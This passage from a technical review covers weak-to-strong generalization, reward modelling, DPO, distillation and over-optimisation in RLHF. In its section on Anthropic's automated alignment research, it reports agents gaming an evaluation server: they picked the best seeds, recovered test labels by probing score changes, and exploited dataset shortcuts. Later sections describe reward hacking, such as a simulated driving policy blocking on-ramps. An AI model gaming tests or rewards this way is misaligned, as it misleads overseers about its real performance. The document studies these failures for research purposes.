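- The transfer gain is the same difference on another dataset.
- The net transfer score is the transfer gain minus any accuracy the student lost at home relative to its supervisor.

The net score matters because a method can improve transfer while worsening performance on the original task. In SEAM, an earlier method included in the tests, the strong model writes reasons based on general principles and the weak model then chooses the label. A Llama student trained this way on HelpSteer3 beat its supervisor by 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but scored 15.67 points below it on HelpSteer3 itself, for a net score of −5.72.

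A student can outperform its supervisor and still do badly on a dataset it wasn't trained on. After plain fine-tuning on weak HelpSteer3 labels, the Llama student chose the preferred response 75.7% of the time on HelpSteer3, 1.7 points more than its supervisor. On Anthropic Helpful it scored 54.4%, compared with 53.0% for its supervisor and 50% for guessing. The strong model reached only 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful when trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels, but 72.6% when trained on Anthropic Helpful's own gold labels.

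Most of the shortfall therefore came from the change of dataset, as it did on average. On unfamiliar datasets, plainly fine-tuned students scored an average of 6.37 points below strong models trained on gold labels from those datasets. When the students were instead trained on gold labels for their own training data, they still scored 5.22 points lower, so weak labels accounted for only 1.15 points of the gap.

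No plainly fine-tuned student that beat its supervisor at home fell below it elsewhere. Students trained by other methods sometimes did:

| Student and method | Training dataset | Home gain | Transfer below the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, confidence loss | Anthropic Harmless | +3.26 | RAIL −0.31 |
| Qwen, confidence loss | Anthropic Harmless | +0.05 | PKU-SafeRLHF −1.72, RAIL −0.51 |
| Qwen, confidence loss | PKU-SafeRLHF | +1.23 | Anthropic Harmless −0.39 |
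| Qwen, SEAM | PKU-SafeRLHF | +3.36 | Anthropic Harmless −8.49, RAIL −2.67 |
| Qwen, anchoring | HelpSteer3 | +0.33 | Anthropic Helpful −2.61 |

Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between training runs, where standard deviations were typically 0.2 to 0.8 points. The SEAM student is the clearest case of training that worked in its original setting but did not carry over to others.

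The Qwen student that gained 1.23 points on PKU-SafeRLHF has a PGR of 1,537.5%:

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 = 15.375

The gold-trained strong model was only 0.08 points more accurate than the weak supervisor, a difference of one pair on a test set of 1,222. The student's gain was about 15 pairs. Variation between runs is several times larger than the gap between the supervisor and the gold-trained model, so another set of runs could have produced a very different PGR, or a negative one. PGR is informative only when gold labels make the strong model clearly better than its supervisor, and it should always be reported with the accuracies used to calculate it.

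To improve transfer, Le and colleagues propose representation anchoring. They suspected that fine-tuning on one dataset pulls the student away from general features learned in pretraining. Their method therefore keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalises the student for moving too far from it:

loss = preference loss + λ × squared distance between the two models' activations

Le and colleagues measure the distance at the last layer, over the response tokens, and set λ to 0.0001. For the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3, the penalty raised the gain on HelpSteer3 itself from 1.71 to 3.57 points and the gain on Anthropic Helpful from 1.46 to 8.19. Averaged over all the transfers, it cut the loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23, but the 5.22-point loss due to the change of dataset remained. Stronger penalties worked less well because the student has to change somewhat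 to learn the task. The results are consistent with feature drift being part of the problem, but Le and colleagues do not claim it is the only cause.

Anchoring still failed for the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3. On Anthropic Helpful, it scored 2.61 points below its supervisor, while the student fine-tuned without anchoring had roughly matched the supervisor. Changing the penalty strength or layer did not solve the problem. The strong model trained on gold HelpSteer3 labels also scored about a point below the weak supervisor, so better labels for the same data would not have been enough. SEAM raised the student's score on Anthropic Helpful to 67.6%, 8.2 points above the supervisor, but lowered its score on HelpSteer3 by 11.6 points. Training on HelpSteer3 apparently kept the student from fully using the pretrained model's ability to judge the Anthropic Helpful pairs.

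Changing the proportions of familiar cases can also remove the gain. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies features that usually accompany the right answer without determining it. For example, photographs usually show cows in pasture and camels in desert, so a cow in a desert belongs to a minority group. The supervisor learns from gold-labelled photographs with a minority share *a*, then labels new photographs with a minority share *b* for the student.

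Their theorem concerns linear models that can all represent the target exactly, so the supervisor's errors come only from noise in its limited training data. The result is simplest when the student does not represent the background in any of the ways the supervisor does, has unlimited weakly labelled examples, and faces a test with equal groups. Its gain is then proportional to

k + D × [(0.5 − a)² − (b − a)²]

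where k is the number of background features the supervisor uses and D measures how far apart the groups lie on those features. The k term is noise that the supervisor picked up through the background and the student discards. The (b − a)² term arises because a fitted line is most accurate near the average of its data. The supervisor's labels are therefore most reliable, on average, for the mix of backgrounds it was trained on, and the student learns from its labels for a different mix.

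If a is 0.4 and b is 0.1, the bracket equals 0.01 − 0.09 = −0.08, and the student does worse than its supervisor whenever D exceeds 12.5k, no matter how many examples the student has. If b is also 0.4, the bracket is 0.01 and the student always gains. Balancing the student's data, a common remedy for spurious correlations, can reduce the gain. If a is 0.1, for example, raising b from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the bracket from 0.16 to 0.

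Liu and colleagues found the same pattern on four image datasets, using ten pairs of pretrained vision models and training only a final classifier on each. When the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data, balancing the student's data reduced the gain in average accuracy for seven to nine of the ten pairs, depending on the dataset. They then retrained each student on the examples it was most confident about, using a loss that penalises confident disagreement with a label less severely. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and needed no group labels. It works partly because, when the student's data are balanced and the supervisor's were not, the confident examples come mostly from the majority group, so selecting them brings the student's mix of groups closer to the supervisor's.

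### Knowledge that the method could not draw out

Weak labels can bring out only knowledge the strong model has, so *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) stresses the need to find out whether the model knows the answer. The automated research by Wen and colleagues at Anthropic shows how much a successful method can depend on whether the model has that knowledge.

The weak model was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the strong one was Qwen3-4B-Base. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 proposed methods, ran experiments and shared results for a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000. They had no access to the true labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked and receive a score for the performance gap recovered (PGR). Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97 on chat preferences.

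Because submissions were unlimited, agents could use the test set to search for better scores. They tried many random seeds and kept the best, and they recovered individual test labels by changing one prediction and seeing how the PGR moved. They also found shortcuts in the other two datasets, where the task was to judge whether solutions to maths and coding problems were correct. In maths, the most common answer to a problem was often right. In coding, one agent grouped the solutions by the language model that had written them and worked out which groups were more often correct, while others ran the code.

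Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that the researchers detected and disqualified entries that used such hacks. Methods that exploited patterns in the maths and coding data also did well on test problems chosen to differ from the training set, so those tests alone would not have exposed the hacks. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the main search on chat preferences, which were harder to exploit, and used maths and coding to check whether the methods transferred.

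The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on maths and 0.47 on coding, about double the human baseline for coding. Another leading method reached 0.75 on maths but made coding performance worse. It relied heavily on the predictions the strong model made before any fine-tuning, which were much worse for code.

The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training infrastructure and a dataset of preferences about helpfulness. Anthropic's summary calls it the agents' most effective method, but the full study identifies it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78, behind others at 0.93 and 0.97. It corrects the weak labels before the student learns from them:

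1. The untrained strong model chooses between responses A and B, under several wordings of the prompt and in both orders. The average margin between A and B indicates which response it favours and how strongly.
2. A statistical model estimates how reliable each weak label is, using features such as the weak model's confidence and whether the strong model agrees.
3. Bayes' rule combines the two into a probability that A is better.
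4. The student trains on these probabilities. Its predictions then help to re-estimate the labels, and the cycle runs twice.

Suppose a weak label favours response A over response B, and labels of its kind are right 70% of the time, whichever response is better. If the strong model gives B a 90% chance of being better, the odds in favour of A are (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.1 / 0.9), or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. The corrected label therefore favours B. If the strong model is undecided, the probability of A stays at 70% and the label doesn't change. The correction works only if the strong model has definite and mostly accurate preferences.

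In production, the best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues attribute this to the first step, where the base model's margins between A and B were too weak to correct many labels. They suspect the cause was a failure to elicit the model's knowledge rather than a fundamental limit. They had asked only for a single-letter choice, without letting the model reason first or measuring the probability it assigned to longer continuations.

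That explanation is plausible but untested, and a model with no useful knowledge of these preferences could have produced equally weak margins. Asking the same model in the ways the researchers left untried would help to distinguish these explanations. If its margins grew and agreed with gold labels, the model had the knowledge and the method could be tried again. Otherwise, the model might still have knowledge that these questions don't elicit, but the method would have nothing to correct the labels with.

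## Passing a reward model's scores on to a policy

RLHF relies on a weak signal twice, first when preference labels train the reward model and then when the reward model's scores train the policy. Information about what people value passes from people to the labels, from the labels to the reward model, and from the reward model to the policy, and each of these three steps can lose some of it.

### From a person's choice to a score

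In the first step, the preference dataset records which response a person chose, but not how much better they thought it was, or why. Kim and Seo's *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment* (2024) cites earlier findings that crowd workers often judge by surface properties such as conciseness, while experts look more at whether an answer is factual and complete.

In the second step, developers fit a reward model to these choices, usually with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

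P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means that people prefer A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only gaps between the scores of responses to the same prompt matter, since adding 10 points to all of those scores leaves every probability unchanged.

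The formula cannot represent disagreement between people separately from quality, so a small score gap can mean similar quality or divided opinion. If 73% of raters choose A, the gap is 1, whether everyone finds A slightly better or most people find it much better and a minority much worse. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) adopt the Bradley-Terry assumption for most of their analysis in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, but say in a footnote that it is unreasonable for data pooled across raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) confirms the effect, finding that reward models trained on how the raters split had smaller score gaps than models trained on a single verdict per pair.

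A reward model can also pick up any feature that helps to predict people's choices. Kim and Seo tried to reproduce a strong reward model's scores with a few hand-written rules. When they trained a policy to write long answers, its scores from the strong model rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 updates and then fell steadily. They then multiplied length by relevance to the question and a penalty for repetition, and used similarity to a reference answer for questions with a definite answer. With these rules, the policy's scores from the rules and from the strong model rose together. For open-ended questions, none of the rules measures whether the answer is true.

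In the third step, the policy learns from the scores. How much it learns depends on which responses appear in training and how far apart their scores are.

### Training on preferences directly

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, removes the separate reward model. In RLHF, a constant β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy for any given reward has a known form:

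π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(score of A / β) / Z

Here π(A) is the probability that the policy produces response A, π_ref(A) is the probability that the starting model does, and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to 1. Solving for the score gives

score of A = β × log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) + β × log Z

The first term is the policy's implicit reward. The second is the same for every response to the prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore put implicit rewards into the Bradley-Terry formula and train the policy itself to make people's choices probable:

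DPO loss = −log σ(implicit reward of preferred response − implicit reward of rejected response)

In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at summarisation and dialogue, and was much simpler to run.

DPO has a weakness when each pair has only one label, as is common. If that label favours A, the data show A winning 100% of the time, and no finite gap corresponds to a probability of 100%. DPO can therefore always lower its loss by widening the gap, which drives the rejected response towards zero probability. The constant β can slow this down but doesn't change the end point. Fisch and colleagues prove this for a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every response, trained on pairs that share no responses. The preferred responses need only a probability above zero, so some optimal policies almost never produce any response from the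 training data and instead produce responses that nobody has compared.

Swamy and colleagues point out that an explicit reward model gets its information about preferences from the same dataset that could train the policy directly, so using it as an intermediate step can only lose information. They prove that RLHF and DPO arrive at the same policy if optimisation is exact and the policy and reward model can represent the same reward functions. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also finds the two methods equal when both models can represent what they need to, and studies how their performance differs when one cannot.

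In practice, methods that train a reward model and then sample new responses from the policy usually do better than DPO. Swamy and colleagues find the most support for the explanation that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn this simpler task more easily from the same comparisons, and reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that are optimal for some simple reward. If they are right, training a reward model first helps by ruling out complicated policies that fit the labels just as well. A simple reward can still be wrong, such as one that favors longer responses.

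### Distilling the scores

To distil a reward model into a policy, Fisch and colleagues penalise the squared difference between the gap in scores and the gap in implicit rewards for any two responses to a prompt:

loss = [(score of A − score of B) − β × log((π(A) / π_ref(A)) / (π(B) / π_ref(B)))]²

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 3 and B a score of 2, β is 0.5, and the starting model produces A 2% of the time and B 4% of the time. Real responses are far less probable, but only the ratios matter. At the start, the policy equals the starting model, so the implicit gap is 0 and the loss is (1 − 0)² = 1. If training then raises A to 6% and lowers B to 3%, A is 3 times as probable as before and B is 0.75 times as probable, so the implicit gap is 0.5 × log(3 / 0.75) = 0.693 and the loss is (1 − 0.693)² = 0.094.

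| Probability of A | Probability of B | Implicit gap | Distillation loss | DPO loss if A is preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4% | 0 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 6% | 3% | 0.69 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| 7.4% | 2% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.31 |
| 8% | 1% | 1.39 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The distillation loss is lowest when the policy makes A about 3.7 times as probable as B. If the policy favors A more strongly than that, the distillation loss rises, while the DPO loss keeps falling.

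Fisch and colleagues' first theorem connects this loss to RLHF. A policy that minimises the distillation loss for some reward also maximises the RLHF objective for that reward, at any β above zero, under these conditions:

- The starting model gives every possible response a probability above zero.
- The distribution of training pairs gives a probability above zero to every pair of possible responses, for every prompt that the RLHF objective covers.
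- The reward is a fixed, finite number for each response.
- The minimum is over all possible policies, not just those that a particular network can represent.

The optimal RLHF policy has implicit gaps equal to the score gaps, so its loss is zero on every pair. Any policy with zero loss must have the same ratio of probabilities between any two responses as the optimal one. Since the probabilities add up to 1, it must be the optimal policy.

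Real training data cannot satisfy the second condition, because they contain only a few of the possible responses to each prompt. In the example, a policy that produces A 0.74% of the time and B 0.2% of the time also has zero loss on the pair, and the loss does not restrict where the other 99% of its probability goes. Distillation does not push probability onto other responses in the way DPO can, because widening a gap that already matches does not reduce the loss. But the policy's probabilities for responses outside the training data still depend on how the network generalises.

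The theorem doesn't require the scores to be right. Fisch and colleagues state it for the true reward, but the same proof works for any finite reward, including one that gives a point for every word. A policy perfectly distilled from that reward would favour long responses exactly as strongly as the reward does. The theorem guarantees a faithful transfer from the reward model to the policy, including any errors the reward model inherited from the people or the data.

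### Pessimism over several reward models

Several reward models often fit the same preference data about equally well. Fisch and colleagues therefore propose a pessimistic version of distillation that uses a set of reward models. It measures each policy's improvement over the starting model using the reward model in the set that gives the smallest improvement. It then looks for the policy with the largest such improvement, after the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

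If one reward model in the set is close to the true reward, a policy that improves under every member also improves under that one, even if nobody knows which one it is. The set must therefore contain at least one good proxy. But each additional reward model can also penalise changes that the others reward. If one reward model adds a point for long summaries and another subtracts a point for them, a shift in length in either direction lowers the policy's score under one of them, so the pessimistic choice is to keep length unchanged. With a varied enough set, every possible change would score worse under at least one reward model, and the policy would learn almost nothing. Fisch and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains a reasonable approximation to the true reward, although checking that a set contains one requires some knowledge of the true reward.

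Their second theorem reduces the problem to finding the optimal policy for each reward model in the set and choosing the one closest to the starting model. The proof exchanges a maximum and a minimum, which is valid in general only if the set also contains the weighted averages of its members. With just the two reward models above, this rule would choose a policy with a length bias, although leaving length alone has a better worst case. If the set also included the average of the two models, which neither rewards nor penalizes length, the rule would choose the policy that leaves length alone.

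Training fits the policy to whichever reward model in the set gives the smallest distillation loss on the current batch, and penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. This penalty makes training somewhat pessimistic even with a single reward model, as if the set also contained every reward model with similar score gaps.

### A test with misleading lengths

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts. They first trained an "oracle" reward model on human preferences and used it to relabel every pair of summaries. They then treated the oracle's scores as the target, so they could score any new summary without asking people. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61% of pairs.

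They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won in a chosen share of cases, from 20% to 80%. Every label was correct according to the oracle, but the selection of pairs misled the learner by making length look more or less desirable than it was.

Fisch and colleagues trained five reward models for the method that uses several, on subsets in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time. They also tested three of the methods on Anthropic's helpfulness data without adding bias, using Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge.

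| Method | Longer summary wins in 50% of pairs or fewer | Longer summary wins in more than 60% | Win rate against starting model, unbiased helpfulness data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Below every distillation method | Below distillation from one model | 64.2% |
| IPO, which aims for the same gap on every pair | Below every distillation method | Below distillation from one model | Not reported |
| DPO with a pessimistic penalty | No advantage over distillation | No advantage over distillation | Not reported |
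| Distillation from one reward model | Above DPO and IPO | Best | 65.6% |
| Distillation from one reward model, with the penalty | Above DPO and IPO | Below distillation without the penalty | Not reported |
| Distillation from five reward models, with the penalty | Generally best | Below distillation from one model | 65.8% |

The harder cases were those in which shorter summaries usually won in the training data, because the oracle tends to favour longer ones. In these cases, the policy trained with five reward models mostly matched policies whose training data had favoured long summaries. This fits the argument for pessimism, since the set contained reward models without the bias of the main dataset. However, Fisch and colleagues knew that length was the problem and chose the reward models' training subsets accordingly. Someone who did not know which feature was misleading would not know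 which subsets to draw. Fisch and colleagues saw no benefit when they instead used reward models saved at different points in a single training run.

On the unbiased helpfulness data, the methods performed almost equally. In direct comparisons, the policy distilled from five reward models beat the DPO policy 49.7% to 46.9%, and the policy distilled from a single reward model tied with the DPO policy at 48.2% each. Distillation seems to be worth the extra step mainly when the preference data are biased.

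### Accurate scores that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still train a policy poorly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied policy gradient methods, the usual reinforcement learning methods in RLHF. These methods raise the probability of a response in proportion to how far its score exceeds the policy's average.

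Suppose a policy gives a good response to a prompt half the time and a bad one the other half. One reward model scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both rank the responses correctly and give an average score of 0.5. The good response scores 0.4 above average with the first reward model but only 0.01 above average with the second, so learning starts 40 times more slowly with the second. Razin and colleagues measure this difference by the reward variance, which is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, taken over the policy's own responses. It is 0.16 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second.

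The paper's first theorem gives a minimum time for the expected reward to rise by a fixed amount, whether measured by the true reward or the reward model's score. This minimum is proportional to the average reward variance across the training prompts, raised to the power −1/3. If that variance is 1,000 times smaller, the minimum time is 10 times longer. The result applies to language models in general but assumes very small training steps and exact gradients.

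A second theorem compares reward models for a simpler policy that has a separate parameter for each response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training raise the true reward arbitrarily slowly, and an almost entirely inaccurate one that makes training raise it quickly. Training is slow with the accurate model because it gives nearly equal scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce, even though it ranks all responses correctly, while the inaccurate model gives a high score to a single good response and ranks almost everything else wrongly. A third theorem describes two reward models where the better one for training depends on the starting policy, because each gives clearly different scores to responses that only one kind of policy produces.

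Multiplying every score by 40 would speed up training with the slow reward model, but it would also widen the gaps between its scores on all other prompts. Razin and colleagues therefore put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with each of five ordinary reward models and a sixth that they had built to rank perfectly but give scores with low variance. ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, served as the true reward. After one pass through the training prompts, the correlations were as follows.

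| Property of the reward model | Correlation with rise in the score used for training | Correlation with rise in the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own responses | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on responses from the dataset | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Variance and accuracy combined | 0.68 | 0.94 |

These figures rest on only six reward models, and the correlations for accuracy are negative partly because one of the six is perfectly accurate but has low variance. Razin and colleagues note that the relationship with accuracy can change with the choice of reward models. Still, the experiment shows that the theoretical problem can occur in a real language model. For roughly the first two passes, training on an ordinary reward model even raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, the true reward levelled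 off sooner and could fall, because the policy exploited the reward model's errors.

Accuracy still matters. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, one model had the highest variance for every starting policy. Training on it produced the largest rise in its own score, but the model was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise to match. Only accuracy matters for best-of-N sampling, which generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This method uses only the ranking of the responses, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

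The theorems do not apply to distillation, which isn't a policy gradient method, but compressed scores weaken distillation too. If the reward model in the earlier example had scored A only 0.1 points above B, the policy would have matched the gap by making A 0.61 times as probable as B, up from 0.5 times at the start. Lowering β could make up for this if the scores were equally compressed on every prompt.

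### Which differences should count

Several later papers try to use reward variance. *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase* (2025) adjusts the scores so they vary more across the starting policy's responses. *MMR1* (2025) proves that, for a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and uses this result to choose training prompts. In small controlled experiments, *Learning from Failures* (2026) found that the gain over supervised fine-tuning also rose with reward variance.

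In *Discretizing Reward Models*, Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026) object that variance helps only when it separates better responses from worse ones. Their example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. A policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer one correct answer over another for no good reason.

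They tested four popular reward models on prompts with several equally good answers. The models ranked good answers above bad ones 93% to 99% of the time, but they gave clearly different scores to two equally good answers 55% to 65% of the time. ArmoRM, which Razin and colleagues had used as the true reward, did worst on this second measure. Part of the rise in "true reward" could therefore reflect arbitrary differences in how ArmoRM scores good answers. Razin and colleagues found similar results when they replaced ArmoRM with another reward model, but that model's scores may also differ arbitrarily between good answers.

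Viswanathan and colleagues' remedy is to round the scores. They run the reward model several times, each time with a small random part of the network switched off, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group responses whose scores are too close to tell apart and give each group a whole-number reward. In one test, they trained reward models on preferences that mostly favoured following instructions, with 20% favouring hedging words such as "possibly". A policy trained on the raw scores hedged constantly and followed instructions less well, while rounding largely prevented this. With the four public reward models, rounding gave clearly better results in 10 of 24 comparisons and no clear difference in the other 14. In one of those 14, however, the average maths score fell from 51.6 to 33.4 because one training run went badly wrong.

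Many reinforcement learning methods divide each score's distance from the average by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. This would remove the slow start in the earlier example, since both reward models' scores would become +1 for the good response and −1 for the bad one. But it also enlarges meaningless differences. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) argues that this happens with image generators, whose reward models give almost the same score to similar images. Training then responds mostly to tiny score differences, and image quality can fall as the scores rise.

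Some errors can even speed up learning. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Razin's group, considers a policy that often produces a mediocre response and rarely the best one. In one simulation, the best response had a reward of 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy first concentrated on the mediocre response for a long time. When the reward model wrongly scored the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moved straight to the best one. Other errors, such as a wrong score for a response the policy almost never produces, made little difference.

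Shang and colleagues used this analysis to design a new accuracy measure that ignores ranking errors when the rejected responses all score below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the rise in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that rise stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Even a measure adapted to the policy is therefore a weak predictor of which reward model will improve it most.

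## What optimisation does to the link between proxy and target

A reward model's scores can closely match the true reward on a policy's ordinary responses and still be a poor guide for training, because training changes which responses the policy produces. Suppose a policy's responses are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 10, and a reward model scores 99% of them correctly. The other 1% contain an invented citation and deserve a 2, but the reward model gives them an 11. The correlation between score and quality across all responses is still 0.95.

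The best RLHF policy weights each answer's probability under the starting model by exp(score / β). β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model, so a lower β allows harder optimisation.

| β | Answers with an invented citation | Average score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 3% | 7.0 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 8% | 8.3 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 22% | 9.4 | 7.5 |
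| 0.5 | 60% | 10.4 | 5.0 |
| 0.25 | 96% | 10.9 | 2.3 |

At first the policy mostly replaces poor answers with better ones, so quality rises with the score. But every answer that scores above 10 contains an invented citation, so as the policy concentrates on those answers, it gets worse while its score keeps improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation. The correlation of 0.95 was accurate for the earlier mixture of answers, which the trained policy no longer produces.

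Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove an exact version of this in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. The gain in true reward equals the covariance, over the starting model's responses, between the true reward and exp(score / β) divided by its average. When β is large, exp(score / β) is nearly linear in the score, so ordinary correlation is a good guide to the gain. When β is small, a few top-scoring responses dominate the covariance. Scoring errors are also exponentiated, so if the reward model overrates a response by 2 points, the policy gives it about 7 times the weight it should at β = 1, and about 55 times at β = 0.5.

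### Where the gain peaks

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this curve in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A fixed "gold" reward model stood in for human raters, and they optimised policies against proxy reward models of various sizes. They measured how far each policy had moved by its KL divergence from the starting model. This is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes a response than the starting model did. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

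best-of-n sampling: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-n sampling, the gain peaks at d = a / (2b), where it equals a² / (4b), and returns to zero at twice that distance. The KL divergence, d², is about log n − (n − 1) / n for this method. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples per question. Sixteen samples give a gain of 0.99, and 100,000 give only 1.14.

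As KL divergence increased, reinforcement learning both improved and over-optimised more slowly than best-of-n sampling. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but over-optimised by about the same amount. The constants changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, which made the gold score predictable. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

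Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods like DPO, which train on preferences directly, and found that the over-optimisation formula for reinforcement learning also fits them when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for response length did not prevent over-optimisation.

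Estimating a and b requires gold scores, so developers without them cannot use the formulas to find the peak. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related theoretical argument about agents that pursue outcomes in complex environments. Under the paper's conditions, a capable enough agent with a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while limiting its capability to the right degree produces valuable results.

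### What a correlation guarantees

A correlation measured on the starting policy's responses does give a guarantee, but it weakens as the policy moves away. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider a proxy that has correlation r with the true reward over the behaviour of a base policy, such as the starting model. The derivation has four steps:

1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the base policy's responses.
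2. Write the proxy as r × true reward + error. Over the base policy's responses, the error has mean 0 and variance 1 + r² − 2r² = 1 − r².
3. Average over the new policy's responses instead. The proxy gain is then r × true gain + average error.
4. Limit the average error. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it is at most √((1 − r²) × χ²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average over the base policy's responses of (new probability / old probability − 1)². Rearranging gives

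true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

with both gains in standard deviations. Suppose r is 0.8, so 1 − r² is 0.36. A policy that makes half of the responses 50% more likely and the other half 50% less likely has a divergence of 0.25. If its proxy gain is 0.5, its true gain is at least (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.25. A policy that keeps only a fifth of the responses, and makes each of them five times as likely, has a divergence of 4. If its proxy gain is 1, the bound is (1 − 1.2) / 0.8 = −0.25. Its proxy reward has risen twice as much, but there is no longer any guarantee that its true reward has risen at all.

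At r = 0.8, the bound is positive only if the proxy gain is more than 0.6 times the square root of the divergence. A policy can therefore lose the guarantee if it diverges a lot for a small proxy gain.

The bound can be negative even when the policy has improved. If the two rewards follow a joint normal distribution and training simply favours high scores, the true gain stays at 0.8 times the proxy gain however far the policy moves. The bound still falls to zero at a proxy gain of about 1.3 standard deviations, because it allows for the worst possible pattern of errors.

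The invented citations come close to that worst pattern. At β = 1, the bound guarantees an average quality of at least 7.1, and the actual average is 7.5. At β = 0.5, it guarantees at least 4.9, just below the policy's starting quality, and the actual average is 5.0. But these guarantees require knowing the correlation exactly. A random check of 50 answers would contain no invented citations about 60% of the time. The measured correlation would then be 1, and the bound would wrongly imply that quality rises as fast as the score.

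Laidlaw and colleagues say reward hacking occurs when optimising a correlated proxy lowers the true reward below the base policy's level. They observed it in all five environments they tested. In a traffic simulator, average speed was a good proxy for short journeys under normal driving, but a policy trained on it blocked motorway on-ramps so that the other cars could go faster. Their language-model experiment used a large reward model to stand in for the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy. Optimising the proxy without a penalty lowered the true reward from 16.37 to 9.16, but the true reward rose to 16.81 with a KL penalty and 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty. They did not train a policy directly on the large reward model because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too.

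New labels are most useful on the behaviour that optimisation produces. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) collect preferences between the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy and that of a reference policy, and use them to learn a correction to the proxy. In simulated environments, this took far fewer preferences than learning a reward from scratch.

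### Rare but enormous errors

The usual KL penalty can fail to stop a policy from exploiting very rare errors, because it grows with the logarithm of the factor by which a response's probability changes. The chi-squared divergence grows with the factor itself. If 1% of the original model's answers had invented citations, a policy that produced only those answers, in the same relative proportions, would have a KL divergence of 4.6 from the original model and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

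This difference matters most when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1 / t³. One response in 10¹⁸ is then overrated by more than a million points. A policy that gives such responses 0.1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by more than 1,000 points with almost no change in its usefulness. Its KL divergence from the original policy is about 0.03, but its chi-squared divergence is about a trillion.

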